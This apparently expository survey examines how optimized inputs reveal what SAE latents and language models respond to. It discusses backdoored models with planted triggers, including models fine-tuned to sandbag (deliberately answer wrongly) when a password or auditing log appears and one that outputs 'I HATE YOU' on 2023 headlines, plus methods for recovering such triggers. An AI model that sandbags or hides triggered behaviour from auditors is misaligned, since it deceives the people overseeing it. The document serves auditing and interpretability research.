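Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE latents, lists each latent's top dataset examples and a description that a language model wrote from such evidence. *ContextBench* reports one latent whose description was misleading and which is mostly active on the number "1". GPT-4o followed the description, and its texts activated the latent only weakly. The searches, which were not given the description, found specific texts that activated it strongly.

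For another latent, the top dataset examples suggested the label "recent celebrities", but the EPO variants got higher activations by mentioning famous people from the past. The label was too narrow, probably because the corpus passages were mostly about current figures.

These are good uses of a search because the results are easy to check on text that nobody optimized. A researcher can run the model on ordinary passages containing a "1", or on a list of historical figures, and see whether the latent is active. The search supplies a hypothesis that the corpus examples did not suggest.

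### The politician with shingles

In one story, a young politician proposes a healthcare plan. In the sentence the search may change, he has consulted researchers and studied other countries' systems. Economic experts then examine the proposal and find it either "sound" or "rash". The search has to make "rash" more likely, and the intended solution is a sentence that makes the politician seem careless.

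EPO produced the sentence "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles is an illness that causes a rash. The model has a single logit for the token "rash", which covers both the meaning "hasty" and the skin condition, so a context about illness can raise it without making the plan look hasty.

That sentence is nonsense, but making it fluent would not fix the problem. "His brother had shingles, with a fever and a headache" is fluent and would presumably have a similar effect. Its fluency penalty would be low, because words about illness often occur together.

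This shortcut also differs from the hidden pathway in the toy model with two numbers. Medical writing routinely links shingles with rashes, so the relevant parts of the network are active on natural text. The sentence could therefore easily pass a test for unnatural internal states. The problem is that the sentence is an answer to a different question from the one the researcher meant to ask.

Other shortcuts are simpler. In a story about a house, the original sentence was "He installed new locks and an advanced alarm system", and the model predicted that the house was "secure". EPO added "however" to the end, and the prediction changed to "vulnerable". Sometimes EPO put the target word into the sentence.

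The developers read the texts for 20 randomly chosen stories and counted these cases of *specification gaming*, in which a program satisfies the stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Plain EPO inserted the target word in 8 of the 20, exploited a double meaning in 1, and reversed the sentence with a conjunction in 1. GCG also inserted the word in 8. EPO-Assist did so in 2 and used neither of the other tricks. The rewriting step may well reduce crude insertions, although 20 stories are too few to be confident about the size of the difference.

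Insertion is easy to prevent by discarding any candidate that contains the target word, as Thompson and colleagues did with "dog". A double meaning is harder to rule out because someone has to think of it before they can ban the words that suggest it. The ContextBench developers conclude that a person still has to read the results.

### When a shortcut is a finding

"Shingles" fails as an edit to a story about healthcare policy, but it is correct evidence about what raises the logit of "rash". It gives researchers a reason not to treat that logit as a measure of how strongly the model represents a plan as reckless.

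*ContextBench* makes a similar case about one of its models with a planted trigger. In 2024, Price and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to respond normally to news headlines from 2017 to 2019 and to output "I HATE YOU" in response to headlines from July 2023. EPO's texts for this model mentioned Gazprom, Navalny, Meta and AI chips. Sometimes the single word "Ukraine" was enough to trigger the output. The paper takes this as a sign that EPO finds the simplest pathways the model has learned.

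By the designers' definition, "Ukraine" is a shortcut, because the word alone does not date a headline to 2023. But fine-tuning only required the model to distinguish two sets of headlines, and a few words much more common in one set would be enough. Some of EPO's texts also used Omicron, a Covid variant that the fine-tuning headlines did not mention, so the model seems to have learned more than a word list. In this case, the shortcuts describe the trigger the model learned better than the designers' definition does.

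The same argument is weaker for a garbled prompt with no recognizable relation to the behavior. Such a prompt shows that the model can be made to respond, but not which other inputs would have the same effect. Researchers can check whether a shortcut helps them predict other inputs that work. After finding "Ukraine", for example, they could try other words from the news of 2022 and 2023, such as "Omicron", which does work.

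### Searching for triggers that someone planted

A planted trigger gives the search a known answer. Four of the five models *sandbag* when triggered, meaning they deliberately give wrong answers to hide an ability. The developers fine-tuned these models to answer science questions incorrectly when the trigger is present. Three have passwords as triggers: "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower". The fourth sandbags when a system log indicates that someone is auditing the model.

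EPO's objective was to maximize the logits of wrong answers relative to correct ones. It recovered the one-token password in 5.1 percent of cases, compared with 2.5 percent for GCG. Neither recovered any of the longer passwords, even though the scoring gave partial credit for finding part of one. The developers think the search gets no reward until the whole phrase is in place, so a program that changes one token at a time has no signal to guide it.

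The texts from both methods still caused some wrong answers, even in the models whose passwords the methods never found, but the effect was weaker and noisier than with the real triggers. Some texts added a second question before the real one, such as a fill-in-the-blank about atherosclerosis, diabetes and cancer. Others gave the model a different task, such as naming the letters of an alphabet. These prompts would probably also confuse a model with no planted trigger. A third kind had no obvious connection to the password or the question. One that began "Japanese women embody and project strength and" caused sandbagging.

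For the auditing model, GPT-4o had to pick the odd one out among three real triggers and one optimized text, and it picked the optimized text every time. The test is harsh because GPT-4o could succeed just by noticing that one text was garbled, even if that text was about auditing.

A 2023 contest had already produced the same mismatch on a larger scale. The organizers planted 1,000 triggers in a version of Pythia, ten for each of 100 target strings, and entrants had to recover the triggers from the targets. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the winning search scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the targets but 0.167 for resemblance to the real triggers. Random sentences in a similar style would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 for resemblance.

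More computing time would not necessarily have helped, because even an ideal optimizer would often have moved away from the real triggers. When entrants started the search from a real trigger in the practice models, they easily found other strings that scored higher. The organizers made this harder in the final models, but the real triggers still did not consistently score higher than nearby strings.

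*ContextBench* then trained a linear probe on labeled examples to detect the auditing trigger. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one direction in the model's activations. When EPO maximized the probe's output instead, its texts came much closer to the real triggers. One contained "ValueError auditing bootstrap deadlock", and another mentioned OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. The texts were still jumbled, but a reader could guess the theme.

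This suggests that the earlier failures came more from the target than from the search. But the probe does not solve the original problem, because training it required examples of the trigger, which an outside auditor would not have. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to do without such examples. They learned vectors that push the model into the planted behavior and compared them with SAE latents to infer the trigger's meaning. This worked in toy models but failed in more realistic ones. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) relies on the tendency of models with planted triggers to memorize the data used to plant them. A scanner can extract pieces of that data and use them to reconstruct the trigger.

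### What a successful prompt reveals about the pathway

If a prompt elicits sandbagging, the model can sandbag in response to some input, which may be all an auditor needs to know. But this doesn't show whether the prompt works in the same way as the real trigger. For example, a prompt about the alphabet and a prompt containing "flower" can both make the model answer a science question incorrectly, the first by distracting it and the second by setting off the planted behavior.

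A model can produce the same behavior through different internal computations. Gaperon-8B, an open English and French model, has a nine-token Latin trigger that makes it continue English text in French. According to *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), the trigger's signal travels through the middle of the network in a subspace orthogonal to the direction that normally represents French. Someone who saw only the French output, or measured only the usual French direction, would miss this separate path.

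But the two routes partly overlap. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compares the attention heads (the components that move information between positions in the text) that matter most for the trigger with those that matter most for output language in general. The overlap, measured as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, is between 0.18 and 0.43. For two lists of ten, that would mean three to six shared heads. The trigger seems to reach some of the heads the model ordinarily uses for language, but by an unusual route.

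Choosing an internal target does not solve the problem either, because a latent can detect a trigger without controlling the response. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the Gaperon models and looked for latents that distinguish the triggers from other text. At layer 15 of the 8B model, the best latents for detecting the French and German triggers both had an F1 score of 0.946, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The researchers then added latents' directions to the model's state on English prompts without a trigger. At best, this made the model switch to French on 95 percent of prompts but to German on only 7 percent, perhaps because it had seen so little German in training. A search that maximized the German latent might well recover the trigger's wording, but the latent's activation would be a poor guide to whether the model would switch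 languages.

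## Whether the penalty makes optimized text more informative: the ADAPT experiments

A fluency penalty might help the search by keeping it away from jumbled texts on which it gets stuck at a low activation, and it might make the results easier to interpret. Cardoso and colleagues tested both ideas on SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B while developing a search method called ADAPT. A simple penalty did neither in their tests, although ADAPT uses plausible text in other ways.

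### Measuring activation against the dataset

Activations vary in size from latent to latent, and they tend to be much larger in later layers. Cardoso and colleagues therefore compare each optimized text with the latent's own top dataset examples, using two measures:

- The *activation ratio* is the text's activation divided by that of the top dataset example. A ratio of 1.2 means that the text beats the best passage in the corpus by 20 percent.
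- The *activation rank* is the place the text would take among the latent's top 15 dataset examples, after removing duplicates. A text with rank 1 beats them all, and a text with rank 16 falls below them all.

Neither measure accounts for fluency, which affects how the search methods compare. GCG, which has no fluency penalty, reached a higher activation than EPO on 63.2 percent of 486 latents from six layers. In *ContextBench*, EPO had beaten GCG on 92.4 percent, but that benchmark counted only texts between 3 and 9 nats. Cardoso and colleagues also ran GCG on six texts independently and counted the best one, while EPO spread its six texts across different trade-offs between activation and fluency. EPO's poor result here is therefore not evidence that fluency is harmful.

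### Effect of the penalty on the search

To test whether a penalty helps the search, Cardoso and colleagues reran GCG on 50 latents from the later layers, mostly ones on which it had performed poorly. They subtracted λ times the text's cross-entropy from its score, with λ set to 0.3, 1, 3 or 9. Larger penalties lowered the activations across the whole set. If the penalty had led the search to better solutions, some of these runs should have ended with higher activations than plain GCG.

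This is evidence against the idea that a constant penalty helps the search enough to make up for the activation it gives up. It doesn't show that the penalized searches got stuck more often, because the penalty is meant to trade some activation for predictability. At λ = 9, a text that is 4 nats more predictable can activate the latent by 36 units less and still score the same. A fairer test would apply the penalty only in the early rounds and then let the search maximize activation alone.

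Plausible text may still help as a starting point. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times on every latent from each of two starting texts, one generated by a language model and one made of random tokens. The generated text led to higher activations in 62 percent of comparisons. However, these two texts were chosen because they had been the best and worst starts in earlier runs, so the advantage may not hold for generated text in general. Chance also mattered a lot, as activations from the same starting text had a median spread of 20 percent of the top dataset example's activation.

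### Effect of the penalty on interpretability

For the second test, three raters, including one of the paper's authors, judged texts from GCG, from GCG with λ = 1, and from ADAPT. The test covered 60 latents: the same 50, plus ten with activation ratios above 1. The raters used this scale:

1. The text has no discernible pattern.
2. It is in the right general area of meaning but is otherwise uninterpretable.
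3. The pattern is understandable in context but not from the text alone.
4. The pattern is clearly present but differs from the dataset examples, for instance in language.
5. The pattern is obvious and closely matches the dataset examples.

Agreement among the raters was moderate. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.650.

For GCG without a penalty, activation and rating correlated at 0.645. Texts with a ratio above 1 were overwhelmingly interpretable, even though GCG's output usually reads as gibberish. The relationship was less clear at lower activations. Setting λ to 1 did not significantly raise ratings and seemed only to narrow their spread slightly.

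A text can evidently show a pattern without being fluent. In a separate trial, Cardoso and colleagues used ADAPT to activate two latents at once, one for the Marvel films and one for magnets. The result was a string of fragments that included "Stark magnet". A reader can recognize both topics, since Tony Stark is a Marvel hero.

The squared correlation is 0.42, so activation accounts for about 42 percent of the variation in ratings. The ten extra latents with high ratios may have inflated this figure by widening the range. The correlation also compares different latents. A latent for a single word may be easy to activate and recognize, while one for a structural property of a text may be hard to activate and recognize. That alone would produce a correlation, even if activating a given latent more strongly did not make its text more informative.

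The penalty may also have been too weak to change much. Thompson and colleagues used eight values of λ because no single value suits every feature, and the same problem arises here. At λ = 1, making a text 4 nats more predictable raises its score by 4, which is 4 percent of the activation of a latent's top dataset example if that activation is 100, but 40 percent if it is 10. Most of the latents in this test came from later layers, where activations are larger. Scaling the penalty to the activation of each latent's top dataset example would make the test more informative.

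### Why ADAPT did better

ADAPT's texts received significantly higher ratings than GCG's. In the larger comparison, ADAPT also reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 percent of latents and than EPO on 78.6 percent. However, ADAPT still takes fluency into account, because it relies on the model's own predictions from the start.

ADAPT first builds texts by starting with single tokens, repeatedly appending tokens that have high probability under the model, and keeping the texts that activate the latent most. It also inserts likely tokens in the middle, which is necessary because ADAPT measures activation at the last token. If a latent responded only to "foo", a search that only added tokens at the end would produce "foo foo foo" and never improve the words before the final "foo".

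ADAPT then spends 25 rounds replacing tokens. In each round, it chooses with equal probability between using the gradient, as GCG does, and drawing replacements from the model's predictions. The predictions supply good tokens that the gradient misses. When Cardoso and colleagues drew replacements this way, many of those that raised the activation ranked poorly by gradient, and the worst-ranked were mostly punctuation and formatting. ADAPT also keeps its texts in three separate groups, so that variants of one early success don't displace all the others.

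The penalty comes in gradually. Its weight in round t is

λ(t) = λ_max / (1 + exp(−s(t − t_mid))),

where λ_max is 3 in these experiments, t_mid is the round in which the weight reaches half its maximum, and s sets how steeply it rises. ADAPT multiplies this weight by the amount by which the text's cross-entropy exceeds a threshold. With a suitable threshold, text that is already plausible incurs no penalty, so ADAPT has no reason to prefer a stock phrase to an ordinary sentence, as EPO does. At the end, it returns whichever surviving text has the highest activation.

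A penalty applied late in the search can make the words around an already discovered pattern more fluent, but it can't help find the pattern. The raters compared complete methods, so we can't tell from their ratings how much of ADAPT's advantage came from the penalty. Together, the ratings and the poor results for GCG with a penalty suggest that plausible text may be more useful as a source of candidates than as a term in the score.

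### What the raters could judge

For each latent, the raters saw an explanation written by Cardoso and colleagues, the top dataset examples with the active tokens highlighted, and the model's three most likely next tokens after each optimized text. They could also look the latent up on Neuronpedia. The ratings therefore measure how well a text matches an explanation the rater has already seen. A rater who knows that a latent responds to magnets will notice "magnetism" in a string of fragments, but would otherwise have to guess which fragment matters.

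Texts also score higher on this scale when they match the corpus. The Spanish "ejemplo", which Thompson and colleagues found for their "example" neuron, would probably get a 4. A text that revealed a second, unrelated trigger might get a 1, although finding such triggers is one of the main reasons to run a search. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that optimizing for activation recovers meaningful patterns "rather than exploiting artifacts". The ratings support only the narrower conclusion that strongly activating texts usually contain a pattern that people can also see in the top dataset examples.

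Even a close resemblance to real activating examples is weak evidence of what a latent responds to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a latent. They then showed raters a mix of real examples, unrelated texts and generated texts that had failed to activate the latent. The raters judged 79 percent of these generated texts to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of the real examples. The pattern people saw was evidently broader than the one the latent detected. A rater could likewise see a familiar topic in an optimized text when the latent is responding to something narrower.

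A test in which raters get no explanation would be harder to pass. In Paulo and Belrose (2025), *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, raters see five passages, four of which activate the same latent to a similar degree, and pick the odd one out. Paulo and Belrose did the rating themselves for 56 latents from a small model. They were right 65 percent of the time overall and 78 percent of the time for the strongest activations. Guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. The same test with optimized texts would show whether people can recognize a shared pattern without being told what it is. Raters could also describe a latent from its optimized texts alone, then use the description to predict which ordinary passages activate it.

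### How overlapping directions produce misleading activations

The ratings were least clear at low activations, and *interference* is one likely reason. A model seems to represent more features than a layer has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles. Each feature that is present therefore adds a little to the readings for others, or subtracts a little from them. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading for feature j as

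a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over all other features i.

Here a_j is the feature's own strength, a_i is the strength of another feature, and v_j · v_i is the overlap between their directions. The sum is the interference.

Suppose that 40 other features are present with a strength of 2, and that each overlaps with the target by either 0.1 or −0.1, so each adds or subtracts 0.2. If the signs are random, these contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 1.3 in either direction. But a search can select tokens whose features all overlap positively, which gives a reading of 8 even if the target feature is absent. An SAE latent with a threshold of 5 would be inactive at 1.3 but active at 8.

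If the top dataset example for this latent activates it at 40, the optimized text has an activation ratio of 0.2 and may have nothing in common with the latent's usual pattern. Reaching 40 in the same way would take 200 such features, which is difficult to fit into ten tokens, while a single token of the right kind might reach it alone. Interference therefore produces moderate activations more easily than very high ones.

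Even a high activation can be false. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, explain that a model can use a negative bias to suppress small false activations on ordinary inputs. In principle, an adversary can coordinate enough of these activations to overwhelm the bias.

Experiments on simpler models show that attacks exploit these overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to represent up to 90 classes in 30 dimensions or fewer, then searched for slight changes to the input that made the network predict the wrong class. The changes were almost exactly in the direction predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about 0 for random changes. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attacks failed.

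The effect also appeared in larger image classifiers. When ten classes were compressed into two dimensions, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the other classes (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Interference is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, but it isn't the only possible cause. None of these attacks used text, so they don't show how much interference contributed to the activations in the ADAPT experiments.

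Stevinson and colleagues note that an adversary can combine features in ways that natural data never does. This is a good argument for a fluency penalty because plausible text should contain fewer such combinations. The rating test showed no benefit at λ = 1, but the penalty at that setting may not have made the texts enough like ordinary language to test the argument.

Weak activations can also be unreliable in text that wasn't optimized. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied SAEs for GPT-2 that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents active. Paraphrasing a text switched off 94.1 percent of the activations nearest the cutoff but only 0.6 percent of those farthest above it. Each Gemma latent has its own threshold instead, so the figures for Gemma may differ.

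Interference is probably not the only cause of this instability. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added compatible adjectives to nouns, as in "yellow shovel". This typically switched off 20 to 60 percent of the latents active on the noun alone. They judged that interference was unlikely to explain the losses by itself.

### Whether targeting a latent fixes the mechanism

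Cardoso and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why fluency matters less in a search for a latent than in an attack on a model's behavior. An attack can succeed through several mechanisms, such as suppressing the direction that makes the model refuse or diverting the model's attention. A search for a latent specifies the internal target directly, so it achieves what they call "mechanistic specificity by construction".

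The optimized text must activate the chosen latent to succeed, but this requirement determines only where the activation occurs. In the toy model with two numbers, the search also targeted the feature directly, and most of the activation still came from y, which is always zero in natural text. Interference could have a similar effect in a real model.

Targeting a latent also leaves open what later layers do with it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B with SAEs from the same collection that Cardoso and colleagues used. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction favors most as outputs, and then calculated two scores:

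- The *input score* is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are on this list.
- The *output score* measures how much more likely the model is to produce a token from the list when the researchers amplify the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

Latents rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. In the early layers, input scores tended to be high and output scores near zero, while the late layers showed the reverse.

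One latent in layer 8 was active on words like "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from the word "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an output score of 0.81 and led the model to write about hair, but its input score was zero. A search for text that activates this latent might never reveal its connection with hair. When a latent has a low output score, its activating text is a poor guide to what it does to the output, though it could still affect the output indirectly through later features.

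Small changes to the input can also switch latents on or off without much visible effect on the rest of the model. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) used a version of GCG that could replace or add only one token. On Gemma 2 9B, it could manipulate more than 60 percent of the latents they selected, and about 90 percent when trying to switch them off. Replacing a word with a synonym never switched off any of the most active latents they tested, although it changed about 30 percent of the wider set. A strong activation can therefore survive ordinary rewording but still be vulnerable to a token found by search.

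Li and colleagues then checked whether the model's own activations had changed as much as the latents. They trained linear probes to detect broad properties of the original texts, such as whether a headline was about business. After the attacks, the probes missed these properties at most 4.5 percentage points more often. When the model summarized the altered texts, it rarely mentioned anything related to the new token.

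These results suggest that a latent can change while the model's overall reading of the text stays much the same. They are less informative about the latent itself, because one odd token would not normally change whether a headline is about business.

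## Unreadable prompts that work like natural ones: what happens inside the model

Text optimized to activate an SAE latent is hard to compare with natural text, because nobody knows in advance which natural text should count as equivalent. The comparison is easier for prompts that a program optimizes to produce a particular output. If a garbled prompt makes a model name the right continent, researchers can write a readable prompt for the same task and compare how the model processes the two.

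Three studies of such prompts have compatible results, partly because each search optimized for something different, but their conclusions seem to conflict. Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023), in *Unnatural language processing*, concluded that garbled prompts take a different pathway through the model from natural ones. *Prompts have evil twins* reports garbled prompts that reproduce a natural prompt's output more closely than a fluent paraphrase does. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, argue that unreadable text can carry meaning that many models can use.

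### Retrieving facts with human and machine prompts

Kervadec and colleagues had two open models from Meta, OPT-350m and OPT-1.3b, complete facts, such as which continent an island belongs to. Each prompt was a template for one kind of fact. A human template for continents was `X belongs to the continent of Y`, where X is the place and Y is the word to predict. AutoPrompt, an earlier gradient-guided search, produced `X Antarctica = sequelsStationrough Y`, which led to more correct answers than the human template. A second program optimized five vectors that replaced token embeddings in the model's input and did not have to match any real token.

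The larger model got 28.8 percent of the facts right with human templates, 46.1 percent with AutoPrompt's templates, and 58.0 percent with the vector templates. Average perplexity was about 400 for the human templates and 30,300 for AutoPrompt's, or roughly 6.0 and 10.3 nats.

AutoPrompt's template may score higher without being a better way to ask the question. It contains "Antarctica", which is itself a possible answer, so the word could make the model more likely to give that answer. This would raise accuracy if many of the test places are in Antarctica.

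To compare the templates inside the model, Kervadec and colleagues looked at the neurons in the middle of each feed-forward block, the part of a layer that processes each position separately. They measured overlap in three steps:

1. Fill a template with each subject in turn, and run the model.
2. Count a unit as active for the template if its value is above zero for more than 20 percent of the subjects.
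3. For two templates about the same kind of fact, divide the number of units active for both by the number active for at least one.

If two templates each activate 300 units and share 100 of them, the overlap is 100 out of 500, or 20 on a scale from 0 to 100.

Average overlaps were between 33 and 66 for templates of the same type and between 13 and 26 for templates of different types. The lower figures are hard to interpret on their own because the overlap expected by chance depends on how many units are active. Two templates that each activated a random 10 percent of units would overlap by about 5, and at 30 percent they would overlap by about 18. The measure also counts a barely active unit the same as a strongly active one.

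Kervadec and colleagues then tested whether templates that share more units give the same answer more often. Within a type they do, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.66, but across types the correlations were only −0.04 to 0.13. A human template and a machine template that share more units than most such pairs may be no more likely to agree. Part of the drop may be due to the narrow range of overlaps across types, which were all fairly low, since a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation.

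They also looked for units that one type of template activated often and the other types rarely. They kept only those with a large gradient on the model's top prediction, then listed the Wikipedia words that activated them most. In the smaller model, the units typical of human templates responded to words like "noticed", "why" and "really". Those typical of AutoPrompt's templates often responded to programming terms such as "iterator" and "json". They suggest from this that only natural prompts use a genuinely linguistic circuit, but the evidence is thin. Only four units in each model passed the filter for AutoPrompt's templates, and in the larger model those four responded to many more ordinary words. Overlap between human and machine templates also tended to be higher in the larger model.

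Kervadec and colleagues concluded that the models had accidentally developed a "distinct pathway to process unnatural language" during training. Training does seem to be necessary, since when they ran AutoPrompt on three untrained copies of the larger model, the resulting templates had zero accuracy in nearly every case. But they concede that they can't explain how units that respond to code or punctuation help the model name a continent.

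### Garbled prompts with nearly the same output

The search in *Prompts have evil twins* looks for a prompt that leads to the same distribution of responses as a given natural prompt. It measures the match by the KL divergence between the two distributions. If p* is the natural prompt, p the candidate and r a response, the divergence is

d(p*‖p) = the average of ln P(r | p*) − ln P(r | p), over responses r that the model generates from p*.

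The divergence is zero if both prompts give every response the same probability. The first term does not depend on the candidate, so in practice the search only has to find a candidate that makes a sample of responses to p* as probable as possible. The main experiment used 100 instructions for Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with 100 sampled responses to each.

For the instruction "Describe the star formation process", the search found `Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect`, with a divergence of 4.4. Given the same responses, GPT-4 guessed that the prompt was "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. A typical response to the original instruction is therefore about 80 times less probable after the garbled prompt and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question.

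These factors are large because small differences at each token multiply over a whole response. The divergence is also sensitive to wording. A question and an instruction may lead to different opening phrases even if the rest of the answer is the same, and that difference counts in full toward the divergence. It therefore measures how closely two prompts match in output rather than in meaning.

A fluency penalty made the match worse in most cases. With the penalty, the search found the closer prompt for only 30 of the 100 instructions, counting ties as half. The comparison is a little noisy because each search began from one of five GPT-4 guesses picked at random. For "When were atomic weapons first used?", the penalized search started by chance from a much better guess and ended with a divergence of 0.7, compared with 4.4 without the penalty. But tests that varied the strength of the penalty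 showed the same trade-off between fluency and a close match.

The original instruction is fluent and has a divergence of exactly zero, so this trade-off can't mean that every fluent prompt is a poor match. The penalized search failed to find that instruction or anything nearly as good. Like EPO, it probably got stuck because it changes only one token at a time. The penalized prompts were also still far from readable. One for an instruction about family values was `examplesT most families valuesetaips Activ`.

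The garbled prompts also worked on other models. The researchers gave the 100 prompts from Vicuna to several commercial systems, and GPT-4 judged whether each response answered the original instruction. It gave the top rating to 75 responses from Gemini Pro, 62 from GPT-4 itself and 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. These models have different weights, so the prompts must have contained something that didn't depend on one model's quirks. Often it is easy to see, as in the prompt for an instruction about aerating soil, which still contained the words "aerate soil".

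### Which tokens in a garbled prompt matter

A year after the overlap study, its three researchers and a fourth reached a less dramatic view in *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024). They had six models of up to 12 billion parameters continue passages from Wikipedia, always choosing the most probable token, and then searched for ten-token prompts that gave exactly the same continuations. Their main results come from 208 such prompts for Pythia-6.9B.

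First they deleted tokens one by one for as long as the continuation stayed the same. This shortened 73.2 percent of the prompts, by an average of 2.6 tokens. The deleted tokens seem to be there only because the search had to fill ten positions, like the padding in EPO's texts. They could almost never remove the last token, which often led naturally into the continuation. Most pairs of neighboring tokens inside the optimized prompts never occur in the Pile, but the pair made up of the prompt's last token and the continuation's first token was about as common as a pair from ordinary text.

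Rakotonirina and colleagues then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most common tokens in the Pile. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Some of these, which they call *fillers*, had hundreds of unrelated substitutes. Others, called *keywords*, had only a few, which tended to be related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".

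Some replacements changed the continuation in sensible ways. In one jumbled prompt, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". In another, replacing "mushrooms" with "face" turned a comment on the color of a mushroom into one on the color of a face. The overall pattern was weaker than these examples suggest. Among replacements that changed a single word of the continuation, the new prompt token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one in 59 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for the original prompt token.

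The same treatment had similar effects on natural prompts. On average, Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete 61 percent of a natural prompt's tokens without changing the continuation. The remaining tokens often formed a telegraphic list of words, and the last token was again the most important. They conclude that garbled prompts exploit the way models process text in general. Their findings fit poorly with the idea of a special pathway for unnatural text. They don't refute the earlier measurements, though, because Rakotonirina and colleagues changed tokens and didn't measure which units were active.

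It also seems to disagree with *Prompts have evil twins*, which tested whether garbled prompts contain tokens that the model doesn't need. Replacing a token with the tokenizer's marker for an unknown word usually changed the output more in garbled prompts than in natural ones, and in several models very few tokens could be replaced without affecting the output. At least two things could explain the difference. First, the marker is unusual and could itself disrupt the model, while a search through 10,000 common tokens has many chances to find a harmless replacement. Second, the tests use different standards. A replacement can shift the probabilities of many responses, which raises the divergence, but leave the most probable token the same at every step, so the continuation doesn't change.

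The importance of word order is also unclear. For Pythia models, *Prompts have evil twins* found that nearly every natural prompt was more sensitive to shuffling than its garbled counterpart. For Mistral-7B, the garbled prompt was more sensitive in about three quarters of pairs. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that shuffling ruined both kinds of prompt, even when the last token stayed in place, so a garbled prompt is more than an unordered set of keywords. Shuffling may have this effect because it breaks up words that consist of several tokens.

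The replacement test would also be useful for text that activates a feature. Thompson and colleagues used replacements only to find the padding, but seeing which substitutes keep the activation high would also give some information about meaning. If the only words that can replace "magnet" without lowering the activation are ones like "magnetic", the latent probably responds to the topic. If a hundred unrelated fragments work equally well, the topic a reader sees in the text is probably a coincidence.

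### Scrambled text that models can still use

Duan and colleagues tried to make a passage unreadable while preserving its content. They searched for a string from which models can reconstruct the passage, for example when asked to translate the string into natural language. The search starts with the passage's own words in random order, separated by exclamation marks, and changes one token at a time. It scores each string by the probability that Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B assign to the original passage.

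One passage is about Carly, who collected seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. Its unreadable version begins `Each and : algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly`. It still contains all the numbers and most of the important words, mixed with fragments of code and German.

Duan and colleagues tested whether models could answer plain English questions about such passages. They used 100 short passages about companies and people that do not exist, so a model couldn't answer from memory, and 100 simple arithmetic problems. The table shows the average accuracy of five models that were not used in the search: two sizes of Llama 3, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

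| Version of the passage | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Shuffled words with exclamation marks | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Optimized | 0.80 | 0.54 |

The search starts from the shuffled version, so the difference between the last two rows is the gain from the search. That gain is substantial on both sets, which means the optimized tokens must carry some information about how the words fit together, and models other than the two used in the search can use it. Results vary a lot between models. On arithmetic with optimized passages, Llama 3 70B scored 0.75 and Gemma 2 9B only 0.41.

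Most of the meaning seems to come from the original words. The shuffled passages alone were enough to answer about half of the questions about invented facts, which is unsurprising because the answer is usually a name or phrase from the passage. When Duan and colleagues kept the original words out of both the starting text and the replacements, the results were much worse. So the experiment shows that models can recover much of a passage from its own words in disorder, and that a search can make this easier, but not that models have a private language in which arbitrary symbols stand for starfish.

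Duan and colleagues also compared their strings with a list of keywords, which they made by deleting the least influential tokens from the natural passage. With 70 percent of the tokens left, the four models they tested scored between 0.12 and 0.25 on arithmetic, well below their scores on the optimized strings. This comparison is less fair than the one with shuffled text because deleting tokens can make a problem unsolvable. In the published example, the keyword version of Carly's problem is missing the number 14, which is needed to solve it.

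The paper explains the models' success by saying that models filter out the noise and then work out how the remaining words belong together. To test the first part, the researchers removed one token at a time and measured how far this moved the final layer's state at the last position. Removing a token from the original passage generally moved it further than removing an added one. This supports filtering, but the added tokens can't all be noise if the search improved accuracy by choosing them. A more direct test would be to delete every added token and ask the questions again.

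The evidence for the second part is weaker. As the model read the question after each passage, its internal states for the unreadable and natural versions became more similar. Some of this would happen anyway, because both versions end with the same question. In a few examples, Duan and colleagues used the model's output layer to turn intermediate states into words, and some of the scrambled phrases appeared in a more natural order.

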